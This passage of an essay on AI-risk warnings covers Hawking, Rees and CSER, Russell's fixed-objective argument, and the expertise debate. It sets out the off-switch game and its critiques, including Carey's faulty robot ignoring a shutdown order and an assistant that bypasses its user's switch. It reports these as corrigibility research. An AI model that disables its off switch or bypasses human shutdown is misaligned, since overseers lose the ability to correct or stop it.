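Some of Hawking's new material was weaker than the old. He said there was "no deep difference" between what a brain and a computer can achieve, and that computers could therefore match human intelligence and exceed it. The premise supports the claim about matching but not the one about exceeding. The op-ed's argument from physics had made the point better. Hawking also warned that AI "could develop a will of its own" in conflict with ours, which sounds more like the evil AI of the teacher's complaint than the indifferent engineer and the ants.

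Hawking's view had hardly changed since 2014, though Silicon UK, which had written of judgement day that year, now thought he seemed to have "mellowed". The op-ed had mentioned ending disease and poverty, and he had also told the BBC that new technology brought many benefits. Readers who knew only the 2014 headline had missed this part of his view. He reminded the audience that he and a few others had called for more research in 2014, and added, "I am very glad that someone was listening to me!"

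Hawking had a practical reason to repeat himself, because every sentence took him great effort. A reporter from the Mail & Guardian watched him move a cursor through a dictionary by twitching his cheek, and suspected that this slowness explained why his latest book was a rehash of the earlier one. McGinty (2018), in *The thing I remember now is that twinkle in his eye*, recalled that ITV News sent its questions days ahead so that Hawking could load the answers. The interview itself was partly a performance, and a magazine writer described reciting his opening question at the request of Hawking's assistant, Judith.

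Hélène Mialet, an anthropologist of science, spent ten years studying how this worked and published the results in 2012 as *Hawking Incorporated*. She interviewed and observed Hawking, his assistants, students, nurses and engineers, and the journalists who wrote about him. A personal assistant dealt with the media and email. A graduate assistant looked after the machines, prepared images and took care of visiting journalists. Students did calculations and extended his ideas. Mialet argued that all prominent people depend on such a network, and that Hawking's disability merely made his visible. She did not think he was a fraud. Her most useful finding for the AI story is that the more people and machines support someone, the more he seems to stand alone. Newspapers gave this impression with the op-ed when they put Hawking's name above an article by four people.

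The study ended before Hawking's campaign on AI began, so it cannot show who drafted any of his statements on the subject. It does show that his assistants and students took part in much of what he published, while he decided what went out under his name, so asking whether the words were his or FLI's is too simple. By January 2017 Mialet was writing, in *Stephen Hawking, Automation, and Politics*, that Hawking seemed to have become "an Oracle".

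In his last years, Hawking spoke about many dangers. In December 2016 he wrote that automation was widening inequality, and that with overpopulation, climate change and disease it had brought humanity to its "most dangerous moment". In March 2017 he told *The Times* that a world government might be able to control threats such as AI, though Fortune (2017) reported that he also feared it could become a tyranny. In November he told *Wired* that AI might become a new form of life and replace humans (Emily Price, *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). He also shortened his estimate of how long humanity had left on Earth to 100 years. Fortune (2018) listed his reasons as climate change, asteroids, population growth, epidemics and war, but did not include AI.

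Hawking died in March 2018, and his book *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* came out later that year. Mind Matters' *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* (2018) reported that the science writer Michael Brooks found the book's remarks on AI "curiously prosaic". Brooks's example was a sentence saying that AI could open up advances in every area of science and society but "will also bring dangers", a phrase Hawking had used in the Cambridge speech.

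### Rees's offices and *Our Final Century*

Rees became Astronomer Royal, an honorary title, in 1995. He later served as president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and took a seat in the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of Parliament. These positions have little to do with computers, but they gave him the standing to bring people together, and he used it for a subject few senior scientists had addressed.

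He set out his worries in *Our Final Century* (2003), published in America as *Our Final Hour*. In its best-known line, Rees put the odds at "no better than fifty-fifty" that "our present civilisation on Earth" would last until the end of the century. This was a personal judgement rather than a calculation. Many people have since made the claim more drastic. CSER, the centre he helped to found, describes the book as giving human beings a 50 per cent chance of surviving past 2100. Yetman (2026), in *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*, likewise wrote of even odds "that we'd survive the century". But Rees's estimate was about civilisation, which could collapse and leave billions of people alive.

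### AI on the agenda of CSER

Rees, Price and Tallinn launched CSER in 2012 to study four threats: AI, climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology. Rees did not consider AI the main threat, although the press coverage, with its tabloid jokes about "Terminator studies", made it look like the main one. Nerlich recounts that in the *Sunday Times* that November, Rees spoke of damage to the environment and of individuals with too much power in a networked world, and gave breakdowns in computer networks and pandemics as examples.

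In interviews from about 2017 for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, said that Price, Tallinn and Russell had raised the concern that people might be unable to control advanced AI, and that Rees was the adviser particularly worried about biological weapons. Rees confirmed this, explaining that building a nuclear bomb takes huge special-purpose facilities, which inspectors have some hope of finding, while a biologist can make a virus more infectious with small equipment that many university laboratories already own. Rees thought that enforcing rules on such work worldwide would be as hopeless as enforcing the drug laws or the tax laws. "So, that's what scares me most," he said. His worst nightmare was a fanatic who believed that there were too many people on the planet and did not care which of them died.

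AI came lower on Rees's list and further off in time. He noted that the machines that had recently beaten the world's best players at Go and poker had taught themselves, and that their programmers did not understand how they chose their moves. A very intelligent machine with access to everyday devices over the internet might be just as hard to predict, which would be risky. This argument is simpler than Hawking's on Reddit because it assumes only a powerful system that nobody understands, without an intelligence explosion or a drive to gather resources. It also proves less, because a machine can be unpredictable without being deadly. Rees called AI "a long-term threat" and placed expert opinion on a spectrum from Kurzweil, who expected rapid progress, to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who in Rees's telling thought human-level AI would never come.

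Rees could hold these opinions and still help to found a centre for existential risk partly because he used the term loosely. Ó hÉigeartaigh kept to the strict definition, which requires extinction or a permanent, drastic loss. Rees said that he did not want to "go into semantics too much" and spoke of "some sort of catastrophic setback to civilization". AI can easily meet his definition without threatening extinction. He also made a case for the centre that holds even if disasters are unlikely. He estimated that at most a few dozen people were thinking about extreme risks, while huge numbers worried about plane crashes and carcinogens in food. He said that CSER would have "more than earned" its keep if it could cut the probability of a global catastrophe by one part in a thousand.

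Rees said the centre's great asset was Cambridge's "convening power", its ability to get the best experts into one room and ask them which scenarios were science fiction. He used his own convening power on 19 July 2017, when he chaired a parliamentary discussion of long-term AI risk for two cross-party groups, one on future generations and one on AI. According to the APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, he opened by asking the audience to imagine how AI would look from the twenty-second century. Edward Felten, a former deputy chief technology officer at the White House, then argued that AI would stay narrow and that an intelligence explosion was unlikely. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson agreed about the explosion, saying that computation always takes time, space and energy. Nick Bostrom replied that a superior general AI might well emerge within a few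 decades, and that it would almost certainly harm humanity eventually if nobody could control it.

On this occasion Rees said almost nothing about how dangerous he thought AI was, but he got Bostrom a hearing at Westminster, alongside two well-qualified people who disagreed with him. A headline about Hawking could not do that, though hardly anyone outside the room heard about the event.

### Rees on what comes after humans

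Rees was bolder than Hawking about the far future and sounded much more like a transhumanist. He told the Templeton Foundation that people would probably try to regulate biotechnology and cyborg technology on Earth, but that by the end of the century a few privately funded adventurers might be living on Mars, beyond the reach of any regulator. They would have every reason to alter their genes and merge with machines, because the planet would be so hostile to ordinary bodies. Post-human evolution would start there, and it would be much faster than Darwinian evolution because the pioneers would be designing it.

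In *On the Future* (2018), Rees wrote that we can have "zero confidence" that the dominant intelligences a few centuries from now "will have any emotional resonance with us". He told the New Statesman (2022) that humans seemed likely to begin a "transition from flesh and blood towards electronic entities" this century. The magazine's writer was struck by how primitive human intelligence is. People had joked about a "rapture for the geeks" when Kurzweil predicted a merger with machines. Rees's prediction was similar, and if people laughed at him less, it was probably because of his reputation.

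Rees did not think the end of *Homo sapiens* would be a disaster in every case. In a recent interview on the podcast The Trajectory, he called humanity a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligent design. The episode's title, "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", sums up his position. Consciousness matters because without it, nobody would be left to enjoy whatever humanity's successors build. Hawking had told the BBC that humans "would be superseded" and meant it as a warning. Rees sees that outcome as bad if the successors are unconscious machines, but perhaps not bad at all otherwise.

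Rees has fairly consistently doubted that AI will wipe people out. In 2022, the year he published *If Science Is to Save Us*, he told the *Sunday Telegraph* that we are "more likely to suffer from human stupidity than artificial intelligence". On 4 June 2023, a few days after hundreds of executives and academics had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, *The Independent* published his view that AI "poses a pandemic-scale threat" but "won't herald the death of humanity". More recently, the podcast Keen On America interviewed him the day after it interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in physics for his work on neural networks and takes a much darker view of AI. Rees still ranked engineered pathogens and the collapse of networks as the most dangerous technological threats of the near future.

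### Reach and durability

Hawking reached far more people, and within hours. Rees's reach is harder to measure. Nerlich found that he and CSER dominated British newspaper discussion of AI and existential risk for some time after 2012. But she searched for articles containing the phrase "existential risk", which is part of CSER's name, so her sample was bound to favour him.

Hawking's BBC sentence has also lasted. On 1 May 2023, five years after his death, the *New York Post* ran a story about it, and Snopes (2023) explained that the quotation was genuine but came from 2014. In October 2025, LADbible's *Stephen Hawking's warning about AI before he died* used it again, when disturbing AI-made videos of Hawking were circulating online. The line about competence and malice survived as well, although Nerlich came across it as a remark from 2017, two years after Hawking wrote it. That line is a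 much better guide to what he thought, but readers need the ant analogy to understand it, whereas the warning about the end of the human race fits in a headline. Hawking could no longer add to his remarks or say which still applied, but Rees was still able to comment, and in June 2023 he told newspaper readers that he did not expect AI to wipe out humanity.

Fame did not necessarily persuade people either. In Archives of IT's *Rory Cellan Jones Full Interview Transcript* (2021), Cellan-Jones, who had asked the question in 2014, recalled that people who knew more about AI than Hawking had called the warning "slightly hysterical" after the broadcast. He had more or less agreed with them. Seven years later, hearing much the same message from Stuart Russell, "whose field it very much is", gave him pause.

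## Stuart Russell's version of the argument

Unlike Hawking and Rees, Stuart Russell had spent his career in AI, so he didn't need to rely on prestige from another field. He became a professor at Berkeley in the 1980s, and with Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. According to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), 1,200 universities were using it. Other AI researchers found his warning harder to dismiss because he traced the danger to a definition of intelligence that many of them had learned from his book.

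### From the textbook to the op-ed

In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, Russell traces his concern to a comic novel by David Lodge. In the novel, a young scholar asks a panel of eminent literary theorists what would follow if everyone agreed with them, and none of them has thought about it. Russell felt the leaders of AI should face a similar question. He and Norvig had ended the 1995 first edition of their textbook with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which mentioned good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion.

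Russell and Norvig went much further in the third edition, of 2010. They gave a paragraph or two each to five fairly modest risks, such as unemployment and the loss of accountability, and three and a half pages to the possibility that success in AI would mean the end of the human race. One of their examples is a machine told to minimise human suffering. Because people always find some way to suffer, the best way to meet that goal is to kill everyone. They worried most about a machine that changes as it learns, and here they quoted I. J. Good on the intelligence explosion.

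Russell and Norvig's textbook also summarises a 2008 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who held that designers should make an AI friendly from the start, while accepting that their design may have flaws and that the machine will change over time. The textbook gives the example of an AI built in 1800 with the morals of its day, which would now be fighting to bring back slavery. The introduction cites Yudkowsky too, as the Less Wrong post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* pointed out. MIRI was "happy to see" its work get "such mainstream academic exposure".

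Students were therefore reading about Yudkowsky's ideas in a standard textbook four years before the 2014 op-ed. But citing his ideas did not imply endorsing them, and the three and a half pages were easy to miss in a book of more than a thousand. Russell says he became convinced only by 2013 that this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. That year he organised a panel on the effects of AI at one of the field's main conferences.

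In November 2013, Russell tried out his ideas on a mostly retired audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. He named five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including everyone dying, an end to ageing and a visit from aliens. He chose superintelligence, because it could help people avoid catastrophes and achieve most of the other things on his list. He asked the audience to imagine aliens announcing that they would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He concluded that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last.

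Russell says that the op-ed's sentence about the biggest event came from his Dulwich talk, and the talk's alien comparison also appears in the op-ed. So although Tegmark organised the article and may have drafted it, some of its most memorable material came from Russell. In the talk, Russell also said that people have some say over AI but would have none over aliens, a qualification missing from the op-ed.

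Russell had a different plan from Tegmark's for making the subject respectable. He explained it to GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, two weeks before the first meeting of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) records his view that worry about advanced machines had long belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the AI community, "usually lacking strong technical credentials". He had run a workshop called "The Big Picture" in the late 1990s and found that most of his colleagues were not interested in long-term effects. Some took any mention of risk as an attack on their field.

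Russell thought the main obstacle was that nobody had a technical framework for studying the problem. He suggested sending about a dozen researchers on a retreat for a week or two, and expected useful results to take a few more years. Unlike FLI's founders, who wanted publicity first, he wanted a problem that AI researchers could work on with their existing tools.

### The trouble with a fixed objective

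Russell set out the argument in a November 2014 essay for Edge, a website where scientists discuss large questions. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) quotes him as saying that "a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility" was enough, without proof that AI would end the world. Meeting this low standard justifies some research, but does not establish how much, or whether AI deserves more of it than pandemics do.

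Russell's argument begins with the usual definition of intelligence, that people are intelligent to the extent that their actions are likely to achieve their objectives. AI researchers applied the same definition to machines. But a machine has no objective until somebody supplies one, so researchers wrote down a goal, or a rule for scoring results, and built machines to pursue it as well as possible.

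People seldom manage to write down everything they care about. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. He got exactly what he asked for, and starved because his food turned to gold too. Russell also gives the example of a household robot that cooks the family cat for dinner because it does not understand that the cat's sentimental value is much greater than its nutritional value.

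A weak machine with an incomplete goal may do little damage, but Russell's essay explained mathematically why a capable one is more dangerous. If a machine can affect *n* quantities and its goal includes only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining *n* − *k* to extreme values, because any gain in those *k* outweighs any loss in the others. For instance, a system that runs a city's traffic and counts only journey times would accept any amount of noise and any number of injured pedestrians to save one second. A better optimiser finds more of these trade-offs, so the same omission does more harm as machines improve.

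The word "often" matters here because the machine has no reason to interfere with things that don't affect its goal. The argument therefore applies poorly to a chess program, since almost nothing outside the board affects its game, and much better to a machine that acts throughout the economy.

Russell's favourite real-world example is social media. He writes in *Human Compatible* that companies set their algorithms to maximise clicks, and that the algorithms learned to change users' minds to make their clicks easier to predict. He blames the algorithms for the resurgence of fascism, among other things. The mechanism is the right kind for his argument, but the political claim goes far beyond the evidence in his opening chapter, and fascism has risen before without algorithms.

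In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2017) published, Russell argued that a superintelligent machine would almost certainly anticipate that people might notice the mistake and try to switch it off. A machine whose only goal is to fetch the coffee has a reason to disable its off switch even if it does not fear death, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Russell credits this point to Steve Omohundro, the AI researcher whose argument Hawking cited on Reddit.

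Russell explains what people would lose by comparing them with gorillas. In *Architects of Intelligence* he says that some apes have better short-term memories than humans, but that humans make better decisions in the real world and now entirely control the apes' future. Like Hawking's argument to the BBC, the comparison doesn't show that humans would go extinct. It shows only how much depends on the goals of the more capable side. Like the alien comparison, it also leaves out that people get to design the machines.

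Russell's argument does not require a conscious or malicious machine, an intelligence explosion, or a predicted date. When people told him that the danger was centuries away, he pointed out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The story is a good warning against saying "never", but Russell overstates it when he writes that the problem went from impossible to essentially solved within a day. Szilard did not yet know which element would work, and he demonstrated the crucial reaction in uranium only in 1939.

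### The off-switch calculation

Russell proposed changing the definition so that a machine should pursue people's objectives, not its own, and should start out unsure what those objectives are. He founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016 to develop the idea. That year, he and three colleagues reduced it to a game between a person and a robot in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), with some funding from FLI.

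The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is *U*, which is positive if the action would do her good and negative if it would do her harm. She knows *U*, but the robot has only a range of possible values and a probability for each. Its objective is to do whatever is best for her. It can act at once, which is worth the average of the possible values, written E[*U*]. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and let her decide. She will allow it if *U* is positive and switch the robot off if *U* is negative, so she gets *U* or 0, whichever is larger, for an average of E[max(*U*, 0)].

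In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) goes through an example from Russell's book. Rob, a robot, is deciding whether to book Alice into an expensive hotel. He thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60, so booking straight away is worth 10 on average. If he asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that she approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Rob should ask.

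The extra 8 comes entirely from bookings that Alice would have hated. There was a 40 per cent chance of one, with an average loss of 20, and 0.4 × 20 = 8. If Rob is more confident, he has fewer such losses to avoid and less to gain by asking:

| Rob's choice | Worth | If *U* runs from −40 to +60 | If *U* runs from −10 to +90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once | E[*U*] | 10 | 40 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
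| Let Alice decide | E[max(*U*, 0)] | 18 | 40.5 |
| Gain from asking | | 8 | 0.5 |

The result does not depend on these particular numbers. The larger of *U* and 0 is never less than either, so its average is at least as high as the value of acting or of switching off. It is strictly higher whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would do good or harm.

Mathematicians already knew that free information never makes an ideal decision-maker worse off on average. I. J. Good was among those who proved this, in 1967, two years after he described the intelligence explosion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied the principle to the off switch by having the robot treat a press of the switch as evidence about what the person wants. If the robot regarded a press as a random event, it would gain nothing by leaving the switch alone.

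The same approach applies to teaching a robot as well as stopping it. In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, Russell described a person who values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51, and a robot that knows neither figure. She first chooses two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot then makes a much bigger batch for her. Two staples would be worth slightly more to her immediately, 1.02 against 1. But the robot might then conclude that she cares mainly about staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9, when it could have made 50 of each, worth 50. She does better to take one of each, because the robot can then infer that she likes them about equally.

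On one slide, Russell called the robot "provably beneficial", meaning that people are provably better off with it than without it. The proof depends on many assumptions. The robot must want what is best for the person, and the values it thinks she might have must include her actual ones. She must know what she wants and act on it without error. Asking her must have no drawbacks. The proof also assumes that there is only one decision and that the person's answer is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about her in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

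### Objections and replies

Russell points out that the incentive fades as the robot becomes more certain. The second column of figures in the table shows how quickly this can happen. If asking lowered the payoff to Alice by even 1 unit, through lost time or annoyance, Rob would stop asking. Once he was sure that the hotel was worth something to her, he would gain nothing by asking.

A robot that is certain about what people want is dangerous when it is wrong. Even a robot that is right may need an off switch, because it could lack some fact about the world that the person knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned designers that an overconfident robot would be hard to correct. Making every robot very unsure would not solve this, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. In their simulations, a robot was most valuable when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted,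 which is a hard standard for any engineer to meet.

People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery, which should not let the child switch it off. If Alice answered at random, Rob's question would be worth half of 10, or 5, so he would do better to book the hotel without asking.

Russell's remedy is quite robust to wrong answers from Alice while the robot is very unsure, but fragile once it is confident. Neth supposes that Alice gives the wrong answer with a small probability, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she deceives herself. When *U* runs from −10 to +90, Rob should stop asking if that probability is above about 1.2 per cent. The same calculation for Russell's original range of −40 to +60 gives a threshold of about 30 per cent.

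Russell and his colleagues had already argued that robots should sometimes disobey. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when people make mistakes, a robot that works out what they want can serve them better than one that always obeys. On this view, a car should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who presses the wrong button.

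This is a reasonable reply if the robot understands people well. Neth answers that the reply gives up much of what made the off switch attractive. Russell wanted robots to be unsure because nobody can write down human preferences correctly. If a robot's willingness to stop depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get the beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Neth's larger example is a robot confident in a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. The robot might go ahead without asking, and a single mistake of that kind would do lasting harm.

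Carey (2017) had made a similar objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a paper funded by MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. He gave his robot a 10 per cent chance of containing a simple programming error, a plus sign where there should be a minus, which made it count a possible harm as a benefit. In half of those cases the harm was real and the person lost 50 units. The faulty robot ignored her order to shut down because nothing she could tell it would change its decision. A 5 per cent chance of losing 50 is an average loss of 2.5, and the most she could gain from the robot was 2, so she would have been better off without it.

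A robot hard-wired to obey the shutdown order was worth more to her, 0.9 on average, until Carey allowed it to bypass the point at which she could give the order. He concluded that people most need an off switch when the programmers have made a mistake, and that a theorem that assumes no mistakes can't replace a working off switch.

Milli and colleagues had a partial answer. In their simulations, a robot was less obedient than it should have been if its model of people's preferences left out something they cared about, and more obedient if the model included irrelevant things. They therefore advised designers to include too many possible human concerns rather than too few, and to err towards obedience while the robots' models remained poor. This would help with a missing concern but do little about Carey's misplaced sign.

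A later paper from Russell's own centre, which he co-wrote, found a problem even when the robot is faultless and the person is perfectly rational. *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) dropped the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. In its example, a woman wants her AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is the old version or the new one. The assistant knows only whether the code it has obtained suits the old version or the new, and all four combinations are equally likely. Running the right code has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new. Running old code on the new system fails harmlessly, with a payoff of -1, but running new code on the old system crashes her computer, with a payoff of -5.

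If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to say yes only when she has the new system, and the average result is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. An assistant acting in her interest will therefore sometimes bypass the switch. If it could first tell her everything it knew, it could safely leave every decision to her, but Garber and colleagues found that more limited communication can make it ask less often. This matters especially for a superintelligent machine, which would know many things its users did not.

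Garber and colleagues showed that a machine built to help someone will not always defer to her, because helping and always deferring are different aims. They did not show that a helpful machine would harm people, since the woman in the file example is better off when the assistant does not ask. But people want an off switch mainly as protection against machines that are built to help and have got something wrong.

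Real AI systems may not fit the game. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a rule for maximising expected value. A model could tell its users that it was unsure what they wanted without choosing its actions as Rob does. Real systems also have to deal with many people, not just one Alice. In undated slides on the Future of Life Institute website, Russell listed difficulties including that people are irrational and weak-willed and that values differ between individuals and cultures. He was hopeful because there is a huge amount of evidence about how people behave and what they think of each other's behaviour. A machine might learn from that evidence what each person wants, but not whose wishes should take priority when they conflict.

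The theorem is useful but limited. It shows that a robot designed to help people, but uncertain whether its actions will do so, has an incentive to let them stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claimed little more than this and called such machines a promising area for research, whereas the phrase "provably beneficial" suggests a much stronger guarantee.

### What Russell borrowed and what he added

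Most of Russell's warning was old. The off-switch paper opens with a 1951 radio lecture in which Alan Turing imagined keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Slides by Russell on MIRI's website quote Norbert Wiener's line about the purpose put into the machine alongside the story of King Midas. In a piece for Edge, Russell credited Omohundro and Nick Bostrom with explaining how capable machines with the wrong values could cause human extinction.

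He also took the off-switch problem from people at MIRI. In 2015 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues had studied how to make an AI "corrigible", meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. They tried adjusting the machine's goal to make it indifferent to being switched off. At best this left it with no reason to protect the switch, and also no reason not to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues gave the robot a positive reason to leave the switch alone, which was an advance, at least within the game.

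Russell also connected the worry to ordinary AI research. In 2000 he and Andrew Ng had published methods for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals from their behavior. He now proposed it as a way for machines to learn human values. Yudkowsky had wanted to pay mathematicians to design a friendly superintelligence, whereas Russell could give doctoral students a problem about a robot and a hotel, and they could publish the answer at a mainstream conference. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the off-switch paper, was finishing his doctorate at Berkeley and about to become an assistant professor at MIT when AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, interviewed him.

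Russell also persuaded at least one eminent colleague. Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on reasoning under uncertainty, wrote that *Human Compatible* had made him "a convert", and contrasted Russell with "outside alarmists and futurists". Martin Rees welcomed the book as a balanced appraisal by "a respected leading authority". Publishers print only favorable endorsements, and other AI researchers, including Oren Etzioni, disagreed with Russell in public. But Pearl's remark shows that Russell's position in the field could matter to someone well able to judge the argument for himself.

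### Terminators, lectures and a call for a ban

Russell disliked the pictures of Terminator robots that often accompanied his subject. In *Architects of Intelligence* he complained that people dismissed autonomous weapons as science fiction because they imagined Skynet and Terminators, "a technology that doesn't exist". He was worried about small armed drones that engineers could already build and that five people in a control room could launch by the million. The pictures also misrepresent his argument about superintelligence, because they show an armed robot that hates people. The coffee machine in his example causes trouble without malice, by pursuing the goal its makers gave it.

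Russell objected to some fiction but used other fiction himself. In his slides, he borrowed the moment from *2001: A Space Odyssey* when the computer HAL refuses to open the spaceship's doors. He also helped make *Slaughterbots*, a frightening short film about swarms of killer drones, because he felt articles and talks were not getting through to people.

When Ford interviewed him in 2018, Russell called himself an optimist. He expected companies to make their machines controllable because nobody would buy a robot that might cook the cat. He compared AI to bridges, saying that a bridge that falls down is simply a bad bridge. Customers punish mistakes they can see, but they are less likely to protect anyone from a rare and enormous one, because the product will seem to work perfectly until it happens. Russell knew the market would not solve every problem. He mentioned a "Dr. Evil" who ignores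 safety altogether, and a lazy society that hands so much of its knowledge and decision-making to machines that it can never take them back.

In 2021 Russell gave the BBC's prestigious annual Reith Lectures and spent two of his four talks on weapons and the economy. The 2014 op-ed had asked only for more research, but he later wanted governments to hold AI companies back. He signed FLI's open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. In October 2025 he signed another FLI statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

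## Were the speakers qualified? The dispute over expertise

From the autumn of 2014, several prominent AI researchers complained that the most famous people warning about AI did not work on it, although they could not call Russell an outsider. They usually added that the people who did work on it were not worried. Nobody seriously claimed that Hawking was an AI expert, so most of the dispute was about what the experts believed and how much their opinion should count.

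### "They don't work in AI themselves"

The most detailed case came from Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and co-founder of iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he blamed the alarm on people "in tech but not AI" and told everyone to relax. He thought they had seen fast progress in pattern recognition and assumed that the rest of intelligence would soon follow. A program could label pictures of cats without knowing that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. A Roomba could find its way around rearranged furniture and circle over a dirty patch until it no longer detected dirt, yet it did not know that houses or humans existed.

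Brooks also argued that faster computers would not be enough to produce a malevolent AI. He pointed out that people had flown winged aircraft for over a century before anyone got one to land on a branch like a bird, and that engineers managed it mainly by working out the mathematics of stalling. A malevolent AI would have to understand the world, outwit people and handle objects better than they do, and he expected each of these to be much harder than landing on a branch. He thought building one would most likely take centuries, though with spectacular luck there might be AI with "the intentionality of a lizard" in thirty years.

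Brooks was claiming that he knew, and physicists did not, how far a good demonstration is from a working machine. He was blunter in a 2017 interview with TechCrunch, which a blogger reposted as *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017). He said that Hawking and Rees had in common that "they don't work in AI themselves", and that people who did work in AI knew how hard it was to turn anything into a product.

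His argument has two weak points. He was attacking the idea of an AI that means harm, whereas Russell's argument applies to any capable machine with a badly chosen goal. His evidence on timing also undermines his own authority. He cited an analysis of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found that experts had done no better than anyone else, and he concluded that everyone was guessing, which would include his own estimate of "centuries".

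MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) praised Brooks for clearing up myths about current AI, but complained that the debate was turning into a "referendum" on people's associations with the word "AI". It argued that someone who spent the day testing image software could easily take Bostrom and Hawking for naïve technophobes.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, expressed a similar view in February 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he saw no "realistic path" from the software he and others were building to software that would "turn evil".

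Oren Etzioni was ruder about Hawking. In *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, an October 2016 interview in Scientific American, he guessed that talking about black holes "gets boring after awhile" and asked whether people would trust those "with their hands on the pulse or Hollywood". Etzioni was hardly neutral, since he ran the Allen Institute for AI, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had set up partly to counter claims that AI could menace humanity. He also partly agreed with Hawking. He said AI could "absolutely" spell doom over a thousand years, but complained that words like "eventually" got lost.

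Etzioni had recent evidence of how limited AI was. His institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass a science test for American eighth-graders (aged about 13). More than 780 teams tried, and none scored above 60 per cent, even on multiple-choice questions. But three years later the institute's own program, Aristo, scored more than 90 per cent on the same kind of questions, excluding those with diagrams. Etzioni knew well what AI could do in 2016, but that knowledge was little help in predicting how quickly it would improve.

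Others made the complaint more strongly. In The Irish Times' *Sorry Elon Musk machines will not win* (2017), Ryan Calo, an expert in robotics law, said that claims of an AI apocalypse came "almost exclusively" from people with no formal training in the field, such as Musk, Hawking and Bostrom. In his introduction to *Architects of Intelligence*, Martin Ford wrote that none of the prominent public figures who had commented were "actual AI experts", although the book includes his long interview with Russell.

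### Galanos and the "expanding experts"

Vassilis Galanos, who studies the sociology of science and technology, researched this complaint. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos 2019) compiles a chronology of public warnings from 2014 to 2018, follows them through the press, and traces their influence on policy documents in the EU, Britain and the United States. Galanos used the term "expanding experts" for people with undeniable expertise in one field whom the public also hears on another. Expertise expands in this sense when newspapers, and then officials, start to treat a physicist as an authority on AI. This differs from borrowed prestige, which attaches to a claim rather than a speaker.

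Galanos found an "overall absence of experts" in these debates. The article ends by recommending that policymakers include AI experts, and that researchers look into the links between the prestigious speakers and the new institutes for studying future risks. FLI's early links to the scientists who wrote the 2014 op-ed suggest that the second recommendation was a good one.

Officials named Hawking after he had spoken about AI, but that timing doesn't show whether he changed what they wrote. Galanos's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 2016 proposals for regulating AI and robotics often cited him. Yet AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* points out that American government papers from 2016 and European Commission papers from 2021 never listed the collapse of society among AI's risks.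 The two findings are compatible, since an official can quote Hawking in an introduction and then write about privacy and jobs.

Russell co-wrote both the op-ed and the standard textbook, so he is the obvious test of the claim that experts were absent. The thesis's list of influential people who called AI an existential threat names Hawking, Musk, Bill Gates and Tegmark, but not Russell. Galanos does allow for exceptions, calling AI researchers only "relatively silent". The thesis also defines AI specialists as people who do the everyday technical work of coding and adjusting systems. That might seem to leave out Russell, a professor known for theory, but a definition that excluded him would be of little use to policymakers.

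Galanos's finding holds up better as a claim about who received attention. *The Independent*'s headline for the op-ed named only Hawking, so readers had little reason to notice that one of his co-authors was an AI expert.

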